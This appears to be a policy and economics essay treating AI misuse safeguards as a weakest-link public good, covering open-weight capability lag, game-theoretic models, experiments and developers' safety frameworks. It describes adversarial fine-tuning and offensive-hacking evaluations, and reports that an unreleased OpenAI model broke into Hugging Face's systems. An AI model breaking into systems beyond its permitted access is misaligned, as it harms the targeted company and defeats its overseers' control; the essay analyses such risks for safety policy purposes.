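Neither trial compared one model with another, which the binding-model formula requires. If people succeeded 10% of the time with one model and 7% of the time with another, a trial would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In total, that is nearly eighteen times as many people as Hong and colleagues had. Both models would probably be obsolete by the time the trial finished.

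Comparisons between models therefore rely mostly on tests of the models alone. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) distinguishes what such tests measure from an estimate of real-world risk. The tests can still show how far one model is behind another, as long as they test the skills an attacker lacks.

### How far open-weight models lag on dangerous skills

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had researchers retrain it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with open and closed models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

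This is a better way to test an open-weight model than asking it dangerous questions and counting refusals, because it estimates what a skilled attacker could make the model do. But even if gpt-oss was less capable than o3, it could still have added to the help available to attackers, because they could reach o3 only through a service that OpenAI controlled.

The comparison is also more than a year old, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has more recent figures. For these tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models, so the scores are closer to the models' unguarded ability than to what the public could get from them. The models' refusal training was still active, however. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

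| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 is far behind the leading models in hacking but close to them in science. If a model's help to an attacker were proportional to its scores in these areas, strengthening the best closed model's safeguards would stop adding protection at a guard strength of 0.63 for building exploits, 0.10 for olympiad science and 0.04 for graduate science.

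The science scores probably understate the differences between the models. GPQA is multiple-choice, and every model scores above 90% on it, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Both tests cover physics and chemistry as well as biology, and neither requires working out why an experiment failed. The scores therefore don't show that GLM-5.2 would help someone make a pathogen nearly as much as the best closed model could.

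Estimates in months all put the lag at well under a year, but they are also too rough to show whether it is longer in one domain than in another. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, compared with a six-month lag in overall ability. Epoch AI's estimates, made at different times, showed a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites an overall gap of four to eight months.

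### Which models bind in hacking

Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 by less than the best closed models led Kimi K3. In the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly higher than GLM-5.2's score in CAISI's earlier test. The evaluators also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

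The table compares Kimi K3 with the most capable closed models on three measures. The last column gives the threshold g* for a closed model, assuming the measure in that row is proportional to help and the attacker can use Kimi K3 without safeguards.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models | Guard strength where protection stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.40 |
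| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Exploits that could run any code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Given the same open-weight model, strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore look mostly redundant or essential, depending on what the attacker needs. A skilled hacker who can take over halfway through might be content with a model that reaches step 17, but someone who depends on AI for the whole attack needs one that finishes. An attacker who needs the most serious kind of exploit gets nothing useful from Kimi K3, which is below that threshold. The middle row is particularly uncertain because it compares one success in ten attempts with seven.

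For ordinary hacking, the model that limits overall protection is plausibly an open-weight one. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack once, and the evaluators take this as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone first gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. Kimi K3's result fits the National Cyber Security Centre's observation that recent attackers have used cheap open models against familiar weaknesses.

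For the hardest exploits, the model that helps attackers most is more likely to be a closed one with weak safeguards. Grok 4.5 is an obvious candidate because of the $24 estimate for cyber, but FAR.AI did not measure how well it can hack. Even if Grok could build only a quarter as many of the most serious exploits as the leading models, it would still help these attackers most if its safeguards withheld almost nothing and the leading models withheld more than three-quarters of their help.

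That assumes the attacker isn't worried about being caught. If he is, he might accept the less capable Kimi K3, because SpaceXAI runs Grok on computers it controls and could close his account.

Both conclusions also describe the summer of 2026. AISI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If that lag has held, open-weight models at the end of the year should be roughly as capable at hacking as the best closed models were in the summer, when the joint evaluation credited those closed models with 20 exploits of the most serious kind.

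### Which models bind in biology

In biology, the model that limits overall protection is most plausibly a strong open-weight one such as GLM-5.2 or a successor. It scores close to the leading models in science and refuses fewer sensitive questions than American models do, and a capable user can remove its remaining refusals. People who can't run it themselves can use it through companies that host it.

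Developers' decisions give some indication of how dangerous such a model might be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced its new filters in May, and OpenAI added layered defences in July. GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as a model released in December 2025. Unless its ability in biology is about half a year behind its general ability, anyone can now download a model comparable to those that worried the developers in 2025.

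Still, failing to rule out help does not show that there is any. The laboratory trial used models from the same period and found no clear benefit to beginners. If h for a beginner was close to zero at that time, a downloadable model of the same standard might be the binding one and still add almost nothing to the risk. It could matter much more to a trained biologist, who would be better at spotting wrong answers. The trial was designed for novices and did not include trained biologists.

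The best closed models could still be ahead on whatever an attacker needs most. If the crucial step is recalling published science, GLM-5.2 probably gives most of the available help, and safeguards on the best closed models add little against someone willing to use it. If the crucial step is a difficult judgement that only the best models get right, open-weight models may not be capable enough to help with it, and safeguards on the closed models may be preventing nearly all the help that AI could give. Current tests can't distinguish between these two cases.

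There is one sign that the gap may be closing. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, but the changes from earlier models were mixed, with no clear jump in capability. If the leading models are improving slowly in biology while open-weight models keep catching up, R will approach h_A sooner there than in hacking. But progress would also look slow if models were already scoring near the maximum on the tests.

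Testers could reduce this uncertainty considerably by giving the same hard biology tasks to the leading closed models without safeguards and to the best open-weight models after retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. SecureBio already had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, and anyone can download the open-weight models.

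## Will developers free-ride less on a weakest-link good?

FAR.AI's tests showed that some leading companies guard their models far more strongly than others. Since most of the benefit of safeguards goes to other people, the usual theory of public goods predicts that all of these companies will spend too little on them. Hirshleifer expected voluntary contributions to come closer to the efficient amount for weakest-link goods than under summation, where contributions add up. A person who cuts back on a weakest-link good lowers everyone's benefit to his own level, including his own benefit, so he can't rely on other people's contributions. Hirshleifer thought this also explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community may survive only if each person does his duty.

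If he is right about AI, each developer has a reason to be careful because one careless developer can undo the others' work.

### Matching the lowest level

Suppose three developers have equally capable models and attackers always find the least-guarded one. Each developer chooses a level of safeguards x, which costs it x²/2, so every extra unit costs more than the one before. Each gets a benefit of b for every unit of the lowest level, m. A developer's payoff is then

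b × m − x²/2

Suppose b is 8 for all three developers. If the other two choose 5, a developer that chooses 6 has higher costs but no added benefit, because m stays at 5. If it chooses 4, it saves 4.5 in costs but loses 8 in benefit, so it does best by matching them at 5. The same reasoning applies at every common level up to 8, where marginal cost equals marginal benefit. A developer never chooses a level above 8, however high the others go.

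A reaction curve plots a person's best choice against the choices of others. In Hirshleifer's diagram for two people, each curve follows the 45-degree line, where the contributions are equal, until it reaches the most that person would ever give. It then stays at that amount, because extra effort by the other person changes nothing. His 1983 article got this diagram wrong, and he corrected it in 1985 without changing his conclusion. The lines joining outcomes that a person values equally should have been straight in the region that matters. He noted that the faulty version would have been closer to correct for rules between weakest-link and summation.

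In the example, every common level from 0 to 8 is an equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by changing only its own level. Each developer's payoff rises from 14 at a common level of 2 to 27.5 at 5 and 32 at 8. The best equilibrium is also efficient, since a common level of 8 maximises the three developers' total payoff.

If protection depended on the average level instead, each unit a developer added would raise that average by only a third of a unit. The developer would stop at 8/3, or about 2.7, although the efficient level would still be 8. The weakest-link rule removes this free riding.

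The developers still have to reach 8 rather than stay at 2. Hirshleifer took the highest equilibrium to be the reasonable outcome, and Varian gives the argument for it. If the developers choose in turn and can see earlier choices, the first can choose 8, knowing that the others will do best by matching it, which eliminates the lower equilibria.

### When one developer has less at stake

Now let b be 8 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. C won't go above 1, so the best equilibrium falls to 1 for all three. The efficient level is the average of the three benefits, 14/3, or about 4.7.

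| Developer | Benefit per unit | Payoff at level 1 | Payoff at level 14/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7.5 | 26.4 |
| B | 5 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | −6.2 |
| Total | | 12.5 | 32.7 |

Moving to 14/3 would more than double the total, but C would lose and will refuse unless the others compensate it. Hirshleifer's corrected diagram shows the same conflict between two people. With only A and B, the two reaction curves overlap up to 5, A prefers 8, and the efficient level is 6.5. Between 5 and 8, any increase helps A and hurts B.

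With stakes this unequal, the weakest-link rule does worse than averaging. Under averaging, A, B and C would choose 8/3, 5/3 and 1/3, for an average of 1.6, while the efficient level would still be 14/3. The weakest-link rule does better only if C's benefit is above about 1.6. Hirshleifer's prediction therefore holds only if contributors care about the good roughly equally.

In Varian's model, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is, so costs matter as much as benefits. A developer that values protection at 8, like A, but has to pay eight times as much for each level of safeguards would also stop at 1. Brooks describes the extreme case for the island, where one resident doesn't think even the first stretch of dyke is worth paying for. His neighbour then has no reason to build anything either, unless the neighbour can enclose his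 own land separately.

Varian adds that even the efficient level of protection is lower under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because each improvement takes effort from every party, whereas under summation the lowest-cost contributor can do all the work. So a weakest-link group may come close to its efficient level and still have less protection than a summation group that falls well short of its own.

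### What people do in experiments

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), tested all three rules in the laboratory. When players took turns, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. When players chose simultaneously, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

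The best-known experiment on simultaneous choice is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). They put Texas A&M undergraduates in groups of 14 to 16 and asked each to choose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player made $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 made only 10 cents. After each round, the players learned the group's lowest effort, then chose again.

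Every player did best if all chose 7, and nobody could gain by free riding. Yet Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that 72% of the players reached the lowest effort, 1, within ten rounds. When the researchers then made effort free, 96% were choosing 7 by the fifth round. After the cost returned, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds, so their earlier success had not given them lasting confidence in each other.

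Pairs did far better under the same payoffs. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Effort showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

The larger the group, the surer a player must be of each of the others before choosing 7. Suppose the only choices are 7 and 1, and a player thinks each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability q. Choosing 7 is better only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. That requires q to be above 50% with two players, 71% with three, and 95% with fifteen. A sensible player may doubt that he can be that sure of every stranger, and may suspect that the others have the same doubt about him.

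Other researchers have reproduced the collapse in groups of six or more. But in *When and Why?*, a survey of this literature, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) conclude that such failures are probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Groups did better when the top outcome paid more and when effort cost less. In some studies, they also did better when they had more rounds or could raise their effort in smaller steps. In one set of two-player games, letting both players send messages eliminated the failures.

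These results are fairly encouraging for a small group of leading AI companies, which deal with each other for years, talk often and can tighten their safeguards gradually. But players in these experiments knew exactly what each level of effort would achieve, whereas developers don't know how strong a safeguard has to be before attackers give up.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested the effects of that kind of ignorance. Students in Vienna played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every member lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. In the weakest-link version, each person had to give at least the threshold amount. In the summation version, the ten contributions had to total at least ten times that amount. Some groups knew the threshold and others knew only its range. Before choosing, members told each other how much they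 intended to give, but these statements were not binding.

| Threshold per person | Chance of reaching it, weakest-link | Chance of reaching it, summation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups, as Hirshleifer would have expected. That advantage disappeared when people didn't know the threshold, even if the range of possible thresholds was narrow. The average contribution hardly changed, but a few people gave very little, which other members can make up for under summation but not in a weakest-link group. When the range was wide, 5% of people gave nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten would include someone who gave nothing, and four of the ten groups were certain to fail because a member had given too little.

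The pledges helped a great deal. Without them, only 30% of the weakest-link groups reached even the known threshold, and with the wide range the chance of success was 2%. The summation results are less certain, because in earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, an unknown threshold cut success under summation from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues had only eight to ten groups for each version, and students playing for €15 are in a very different position from companies deciding whether to ship a model.

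### Do AI developers fit the optimistic case?

The islanders in Hirshleifer's example live behind the dykes they build, but nearly all the people AI safeguards protect don't work for the developers. In the example with equal stakes, 8 was efficient because the sum counted only the developers' own benefits. If each unit of protection is also worth 276 to the rest of the world, the efficient level is (24 + 276)/3, or 100, but the developers still stop at 8. The weakest-link rule keeps developers from free riding on each other, but it gives them no reason to count the public's benefit. For mass-casualty attacks, ignoring that benefit probably causes the largest part of the shortfall in protection, and that part would exist even with a single developer.

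The developers' behaviour doesn't match the theory well either. If they all faced the strict rule and cared only about the common level of protection, none would protect its model beyond the minimum, and their safeguards would be about equally strong. FAR.AI's results show large differences instead. Differences in capability explain some of the spread, since a developer whose model could give an attacker more help has reason to guard it more strongly, but it seems unlikely that they explain all of it. Companies may also doubt that attackers can find the weakest model, want a reputation for safety, fear lawsuits, or think they ought not to help a murderer. The theory leaves out these private reasons to guard a model, which could keep the best-guarded companies from sinking to the level of the worst.

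They don't raise the minimum, though, and there the differences between developers matter. A company with a famous brand, large corporate customers and a stock-market valuation in the hundreds of billions has much more to lose from an attack traced to its model than a small laboratory trying to get noticed. An open-weight developer may also face a far higher cost, because it has few lasting safeguards to choose from. The only dependable way to withhold a dangerous ability may be to leave it out of the model or not release the model, which could remove most of the developer's reason for existing. In Varian's terms, an open-weight laboratory can have the lowest ratio of benefit to cost even if its staff worry about bioterrorism as much as anyone.

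New entrants make a low ratio more likely. Suppose each developer's benefit is a random number between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The average stays at 5 however many developers there are, but the expected minimum falls from 2.5 with three developers to 1 with nine. Protection in large groups also depends more on each member's confidence that the others will contribute. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) conclude in *Secure or Insure?* that in a large group "the slightest rumor" that one player will contribute nothing is enough to make everyone else stop protecting.

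The argument that players who move in turn will settle on the highest equilibrium assumes that later players can match the first. If C published an open-weight model with weak safeguards in March, it can't match a higher standard that A sets in June. C may not have known in March what A would do.

Another problem is that developers can't see all of each other's effort, whereas players in the laboratory learned the true minimum after every round. A developer can read a competitor's published policy and pay someone to attack its model, but can't see how closely the competitor watches accounts or how quickly it acts on a warning. Public tests such as FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's reveal some of this effort, mainly the work on refusals and filters.

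Developers may also not know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, analyse a game in which each player knows only their own. Making it cheaper for one player to contribute benefits all of them. Letting the players talk beforehand can improve the result substantially, but it may achieve nothing if they can send only crude messages. For example, a company that announces "we take safety seriously" tells its competitors very little about what it would pay for. Barbieri and Malueg also find that making players more alike can leave them worse off.

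### What safeguards cost

The outcome depends on the ratio of benefit to cost, but few figures for the cost are public. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the filters his company uses to block help with biological weapons are, for some models, "close to 5% of total inference costs". Inference is the computing work of running a model for its users.

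The figure covers only the computing cost of running one kind of safeguard, on the models where that safeguard is relatively expensive. It leaves out the cost of staff, research and lost customers. Losing customers could easily cost more than the computing, but no public estimate of that loss exists.

A large company can afford filters that cost 5% of its inference spending. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on inference, so the filters cost $500 million. If a catastrophe traced to its model would cut its value by $250 billion, the filters pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A competitor with the same inference spending but only $12.5 billion to lose would need a reduction of 4 percentage points, and might reasonably conclude, on purely selfish grounds, that the filters aren't worth it.

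Amodei fears that companies could fall into a prisoner's dilemma and remove their filters to save money. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Hirshleifer's game is different, as a textbook example that Brooks takes from Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer (1998) shows. Two players can each contribute by giving up 1, and each receives 2 if both contribute. A player whose partner contributes gains 1 by contributing and 0 by holding back, so he has no reason to defect. He holds back only if he expects his partner to do so.

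Competition for customers can turn this into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one developer drops its filters while its competitor keeps them. Its model is then cheaper and refuses less, so it wins business worth 1.5 from the competitor.

| What the competitor does | Keep filters | Drop filters | Keep filters, with customers at stake | Drop filters, with customers at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its filters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
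| Drops its filters | −1 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

In the two right-hand columns, each developer does better by dropping its filters whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both keep them. So whether Hirshleifer's optimism or Amodei's worry applies depends on how much business a company wins by being less careful than its rival. Developers mainly need to trust each other if that gain is smaller than the loss in protection minus the savings from dropping the filters, but trust won't be enough if the gain is larger.

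Developers may be tempted to go without filters less by the cost of computing than by the risk of losing customers whose legitimate requests are refused. Customers are unlikely to notice a few per cent on the price of a chatbot, but a pharmaceutical company will notice if it refuses to discuss viruses. If so, making filters more accurate would reduce the temptation more than making them cheaper. Amodei notes that some other companies have adopted filters too, which suggests that the temptation had not overwhelmed the industry when he wrote.

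### If the least-guarded developer bore the loss

The incentives would be very different if an attack hurt only the developer that let it happen. Grossklags and colleagues call this a weakest-target game. In their example, a criminal who wants to take over some computers, and doesn't care whose, picks the least protected ones. The owners of those computers suffer the whole loss, while everyone with even slightly better protection escapes.

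Nobody wants to be last in such a game, so each player tries to be just above the lowest. If all the others are at the same level, a player at that level can escape danger with a small improvement, and a player far above it can save money by dropping closer to it. No fixed set of levels is therefore stable, and players have to choose at random so that the others can't predict their level. Grossklags and colleagues find that players nearly always spend more in total than would be best for the group. The cheapest arrangement is to leave one player as the target and have the rest spend almost nothing. A later paper by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues (2011), *Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents*, calls this player "the sacrificial lamb".

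This kind of overspending arises because the attacker always succeeds against somebody, so protection only shifts the loss to someone else. It would not be a worry for AI misuse, because when every developer guards its model better, attackers get less help and fewer people die. Grossklags and colleagues also study a version in which a higher minimum level of protection makes the attack less likely to succeed. In that version, full protection by all players is a stable outcome, provided that it costs each player no more than insuring against the loss.

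AI misuse currently has the weakest-link pattern of harm. If someone makes a pathogen with C's model, most of the victims will have nothing to do with C, and A's staff are as exposed as C's. Liability and damage to reputation could shift misuse towards the weakest-target pattern by making more of the consequences fall on C, which would give C a reason to avoid being the least-guarded developer. A public ranking such as FAR.AI's already adds some embarrassment before anything has gone wrong.

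Several things limit this. Investigators have to identify the model the attacker used, which is difficult if he ran an open-weight model at home or used several. Courts can't collect more than a company owns. If an attack does a trillion dollars of damage and C is worth a billion, C faces at most a thousandth of the cost, and its owners may face less.

A developer with little to lose also weakens the other developers' incentive to protect their models. Johnson and colleagues show that such a developer will never spend more on protection than it stands to lose, and the others need only stay slightly ahead of it. Suppose C expects to lose $1 million from an attack and full protection costs $10 million. C will never buy more than a tenth of full protection, so A can avoid being the target by buying 11%. The incentive to avoid being the least protected therefore produces strong safeguards only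 if the least-protected developer also has a lot to lose.

Insurance can also undermine protection in the weakest-link game. Grossklags and colleagues let players limit their own losses separately, for example by keeping backups. Suppose a player expects to lose 10 without protection, full protection costs 2 and full insurance costs 4. If all players protect at level e, each one's total cost is 10 − 8e, so insurance is better whenever e is below 0.75. If one player keeps the common level at 0.5, everyone else insures instead of protecting. An AI company might similarly decide that good lawyers and a separate subsidiary are a better investment than filters that a competitor's model makes useless, although they would protect only its shareholders.

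Varian shows that strict liability, under which a party pays for the damage however careful it was, doesn't work in general for a weakest-link system. If one party must fully compensate another for any failure, the compensated party no longer cares whether the system fails and stops making an effort, even though its effort is just as necessary. A negligence rule avoids this because the court sets a level of due care and only parties that fall below it have to pay. If the court sets the efficient level, each party does best by meeting it as long as the others do, and the standard also gives them one of the many possible equilibria to aim for.

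This argument against strict liability is weaker for AI, because most victims don't run models and so have no safeguards to neglect if a developer has to compensate them in full. A stated standard still has an advantage, and the Vienna experiment gives some idea of how large it could be. Groups that knew the threshold succeeded six times as often as those facing the widest range. But nobody yet knows even roughly what level of care is enough, and a court, or whoever sets the standard, would need to know that.

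Another weakness of reputation is that, after a catastrophe, the public and legislators may not distinguish carefully between the company whose model the attacker used and its competitors. If governments shut down or tightly restrict the whole industry, A suffers for C's failure. Developers then face the weakest-link pattern again, with much higher stakes.

### When a disaster would end everyone's profits

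Shared stakes of that kind can sustain restraint without any agreement or law, according to a model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the model, two firms each choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can go. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Restraint is a weakest-link good in this model because one firm's caution is useless if the other races.

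Let s be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its competitor's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − s)(α − β), the firms race.
- Between (1 − s)(α − β) and (1 − s)α, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium.
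- Above (1 − s)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and s = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The first reflects what the firms gain when both advance, and the second reflects what one firm gains by advancing while the other does not. Between them, the situation resembles the experiments, because the same two firms can end up in either outcome depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research, a higher risk and more patient firms all favour restraint.

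The result is more striking because the firms in this model care only about their own profits. It is less clear that the result extends to misuse, because the model is about the pace of development rather than filters, has two firms and no entrants, and assumes a disaster that ruins both. An attack using C's AI model could leave A's business intact, or even send C's customers to A.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm whose progress becomes visible only after a delay can build a lead before its competitor responds. In much of the middle range, restraint then lasts only if the delay is short enough. Safeguards can be harder to observe than capabilities, because a company that quietly stops reviewing suspicious accounts releases nothing that a competitor could test.

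## Should a developer relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker?

Several AI companies have written the weakest-link argument into their rules. Leading developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will add if a model has them. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared the risk from their models with the risk from competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. A company could use such a comparison to justify weakening its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

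### How the provisions developed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate.

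OpenAI's first framework had no such provision. The company added one in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It applies when another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, provided that it

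- judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a limit that Anthropic's second version lacked. But it compares safeguards, while the risk depends on how much help gets past them, and two models that both count as High can differ widely in how much they would help an attacker. Suppose a rival's unguarded model gives 5 percentage points of help, while OpenAI's would give 20 without safeguards. If OpenAI cut its guard strength from 0.95 to 0.5, it would still be far more protective than the rival, but an attacker using whichever model helps more would gain 10 points instead of 5. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, since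 strengthening its safeguards keeps reducing the attacker's gain until guard strength reaches 0.75. But applying that condition requires estimates of how much each model helps, and such estimates are poor.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, but argued in the new version that certain measures protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". That claim is very close to the strict weakest-link rule, and it is too strong for a company whose model is well ahead of the unguarded alternatives, because guarding that model reduces the risk even if nobody else guards theirs.

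The September version also lets Google DeepMind lower its security levels if a model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. Security here means protecting a model's parameters from theft. The comparison makes more sense for theft than for misuse, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download an equally good one. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow this kind of comparison with open models for security, but is less clear about safeguards against misuse.

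Other companies build the comparison into their definition of a dangerous model. Microsoft measures how much more help a model gives than currently available tools, including open-weight models. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Companies with such rules don't have to announce an exception, because the comparison is part of every assessment.

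### The rules now in force

In the July 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic warns of what could happen if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on: "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic is concerned that if a careful developer stopped development alone, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, leaving less careful companies in the lead. This resembles the weakest-link argument about misuse, but that argument depends on attackers choosing among models. Anthropic's concern is a reason not to stop alone, but hardly a reason to remove a filter that uses a few per cent of a company's computing.

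In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters, exemptions for vetted users and payments to people who find bypasses. For models that could help a well-funded team create new weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic commits to these protections regardless of what its competitors do. They also note that this version dropped the earlier references to hacking, so the promise doesn't cover safeguards against it.

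The third version reverses the starting point for stronger measures that Anthropic has not yet adopted. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective at a similar cost.

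The starting point matters a lot if other companies copy the policy. Suppose two companies start with strong safeguards and will weaken them only if the other does. Both will keep their safeguards strong. If they instead start with modest safeguards and will strengthen them only if the other does, both will stay modest. The companies are willing to match each other in both cases, much as players in the weakest-link experiments could settle on high or low effort under the same payoffs. Under Anthropic's new rule, a company with a clear lead could strengthen its safeguards without waiting for the other, but companies may disagree about who has a clear lead.

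Starting from a high standard does little good, however, if the company wouldn't keep to it. Partly for this reason, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably after disliking it at first. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't add adequate safeguards in time, which gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Using the old escape clause would have given Anthropic another bad incentive, to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Under the third version of the policy, if Anthropic goes ahead partly because of a comparison with other developers, the report explaining why must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors.

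OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It was still applying the old framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking.

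On 18 November OpenAI published further rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*, for training models, letting staff use them and releasing them. Most of the new measures guard against OpenAI's own models getting out of control. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes monitoring, a safety review before each stage, and training without live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that OpenAI limits some powerful capabilities to vetted specialists and, after a release, searches across accounts for people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither account mentions competitors' safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework yet, so the April 2025 provision probably still applies.

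In May 2026, OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements. Its rule for deciding whether remaining risk is acceptable does not refer to what competitors do. But OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

It is harder to tell whether any company has used a provision like these. Williams and colleagues mention no case in their survey. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, with the least careful developers setting the pace, "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund treat the old escape clause as an option that Anthropic chose not to take. OpenAI would have to disclose publicly if it used its provision, but a company whose definition of danger already takes competitors' models into account could relax its safeguards on that basis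 without anyone outside noticing.

### The case for relaxing

Suppose a rival releases an unguarded open-weight model that would help an attacker as much as developer A's would without safeguards, and every attacker who matters can find and run it. A's filters then withhold help that the attacker can get elsewhere, but they still cost money and block some honest scientists. For some of Anthropic's models, filters cost close to 5% of what it costs to run the model. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20%, according to Constantin, although OpenAI introduced it to catch misbehaving models, not malicious users.

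This argument also has an unselfish version. If A spends $500 million a year on filters that no longer change what attackers can do, it could do more good by spending the money on respirators or early outbreak detection, which would protect people whichever model an attacker used. On this view, a company that keeps its filters is paying only to avoid complicity in an attack.

The companies' frameworks don't openly give competition as a reason, but Williams and colleagues suspect that it plays a part, since strict safeguards can put a company at a disadvantage. They add that safeguards can also be good for business, because a reputation for care may attract customers and staff and protect a company after an accident.

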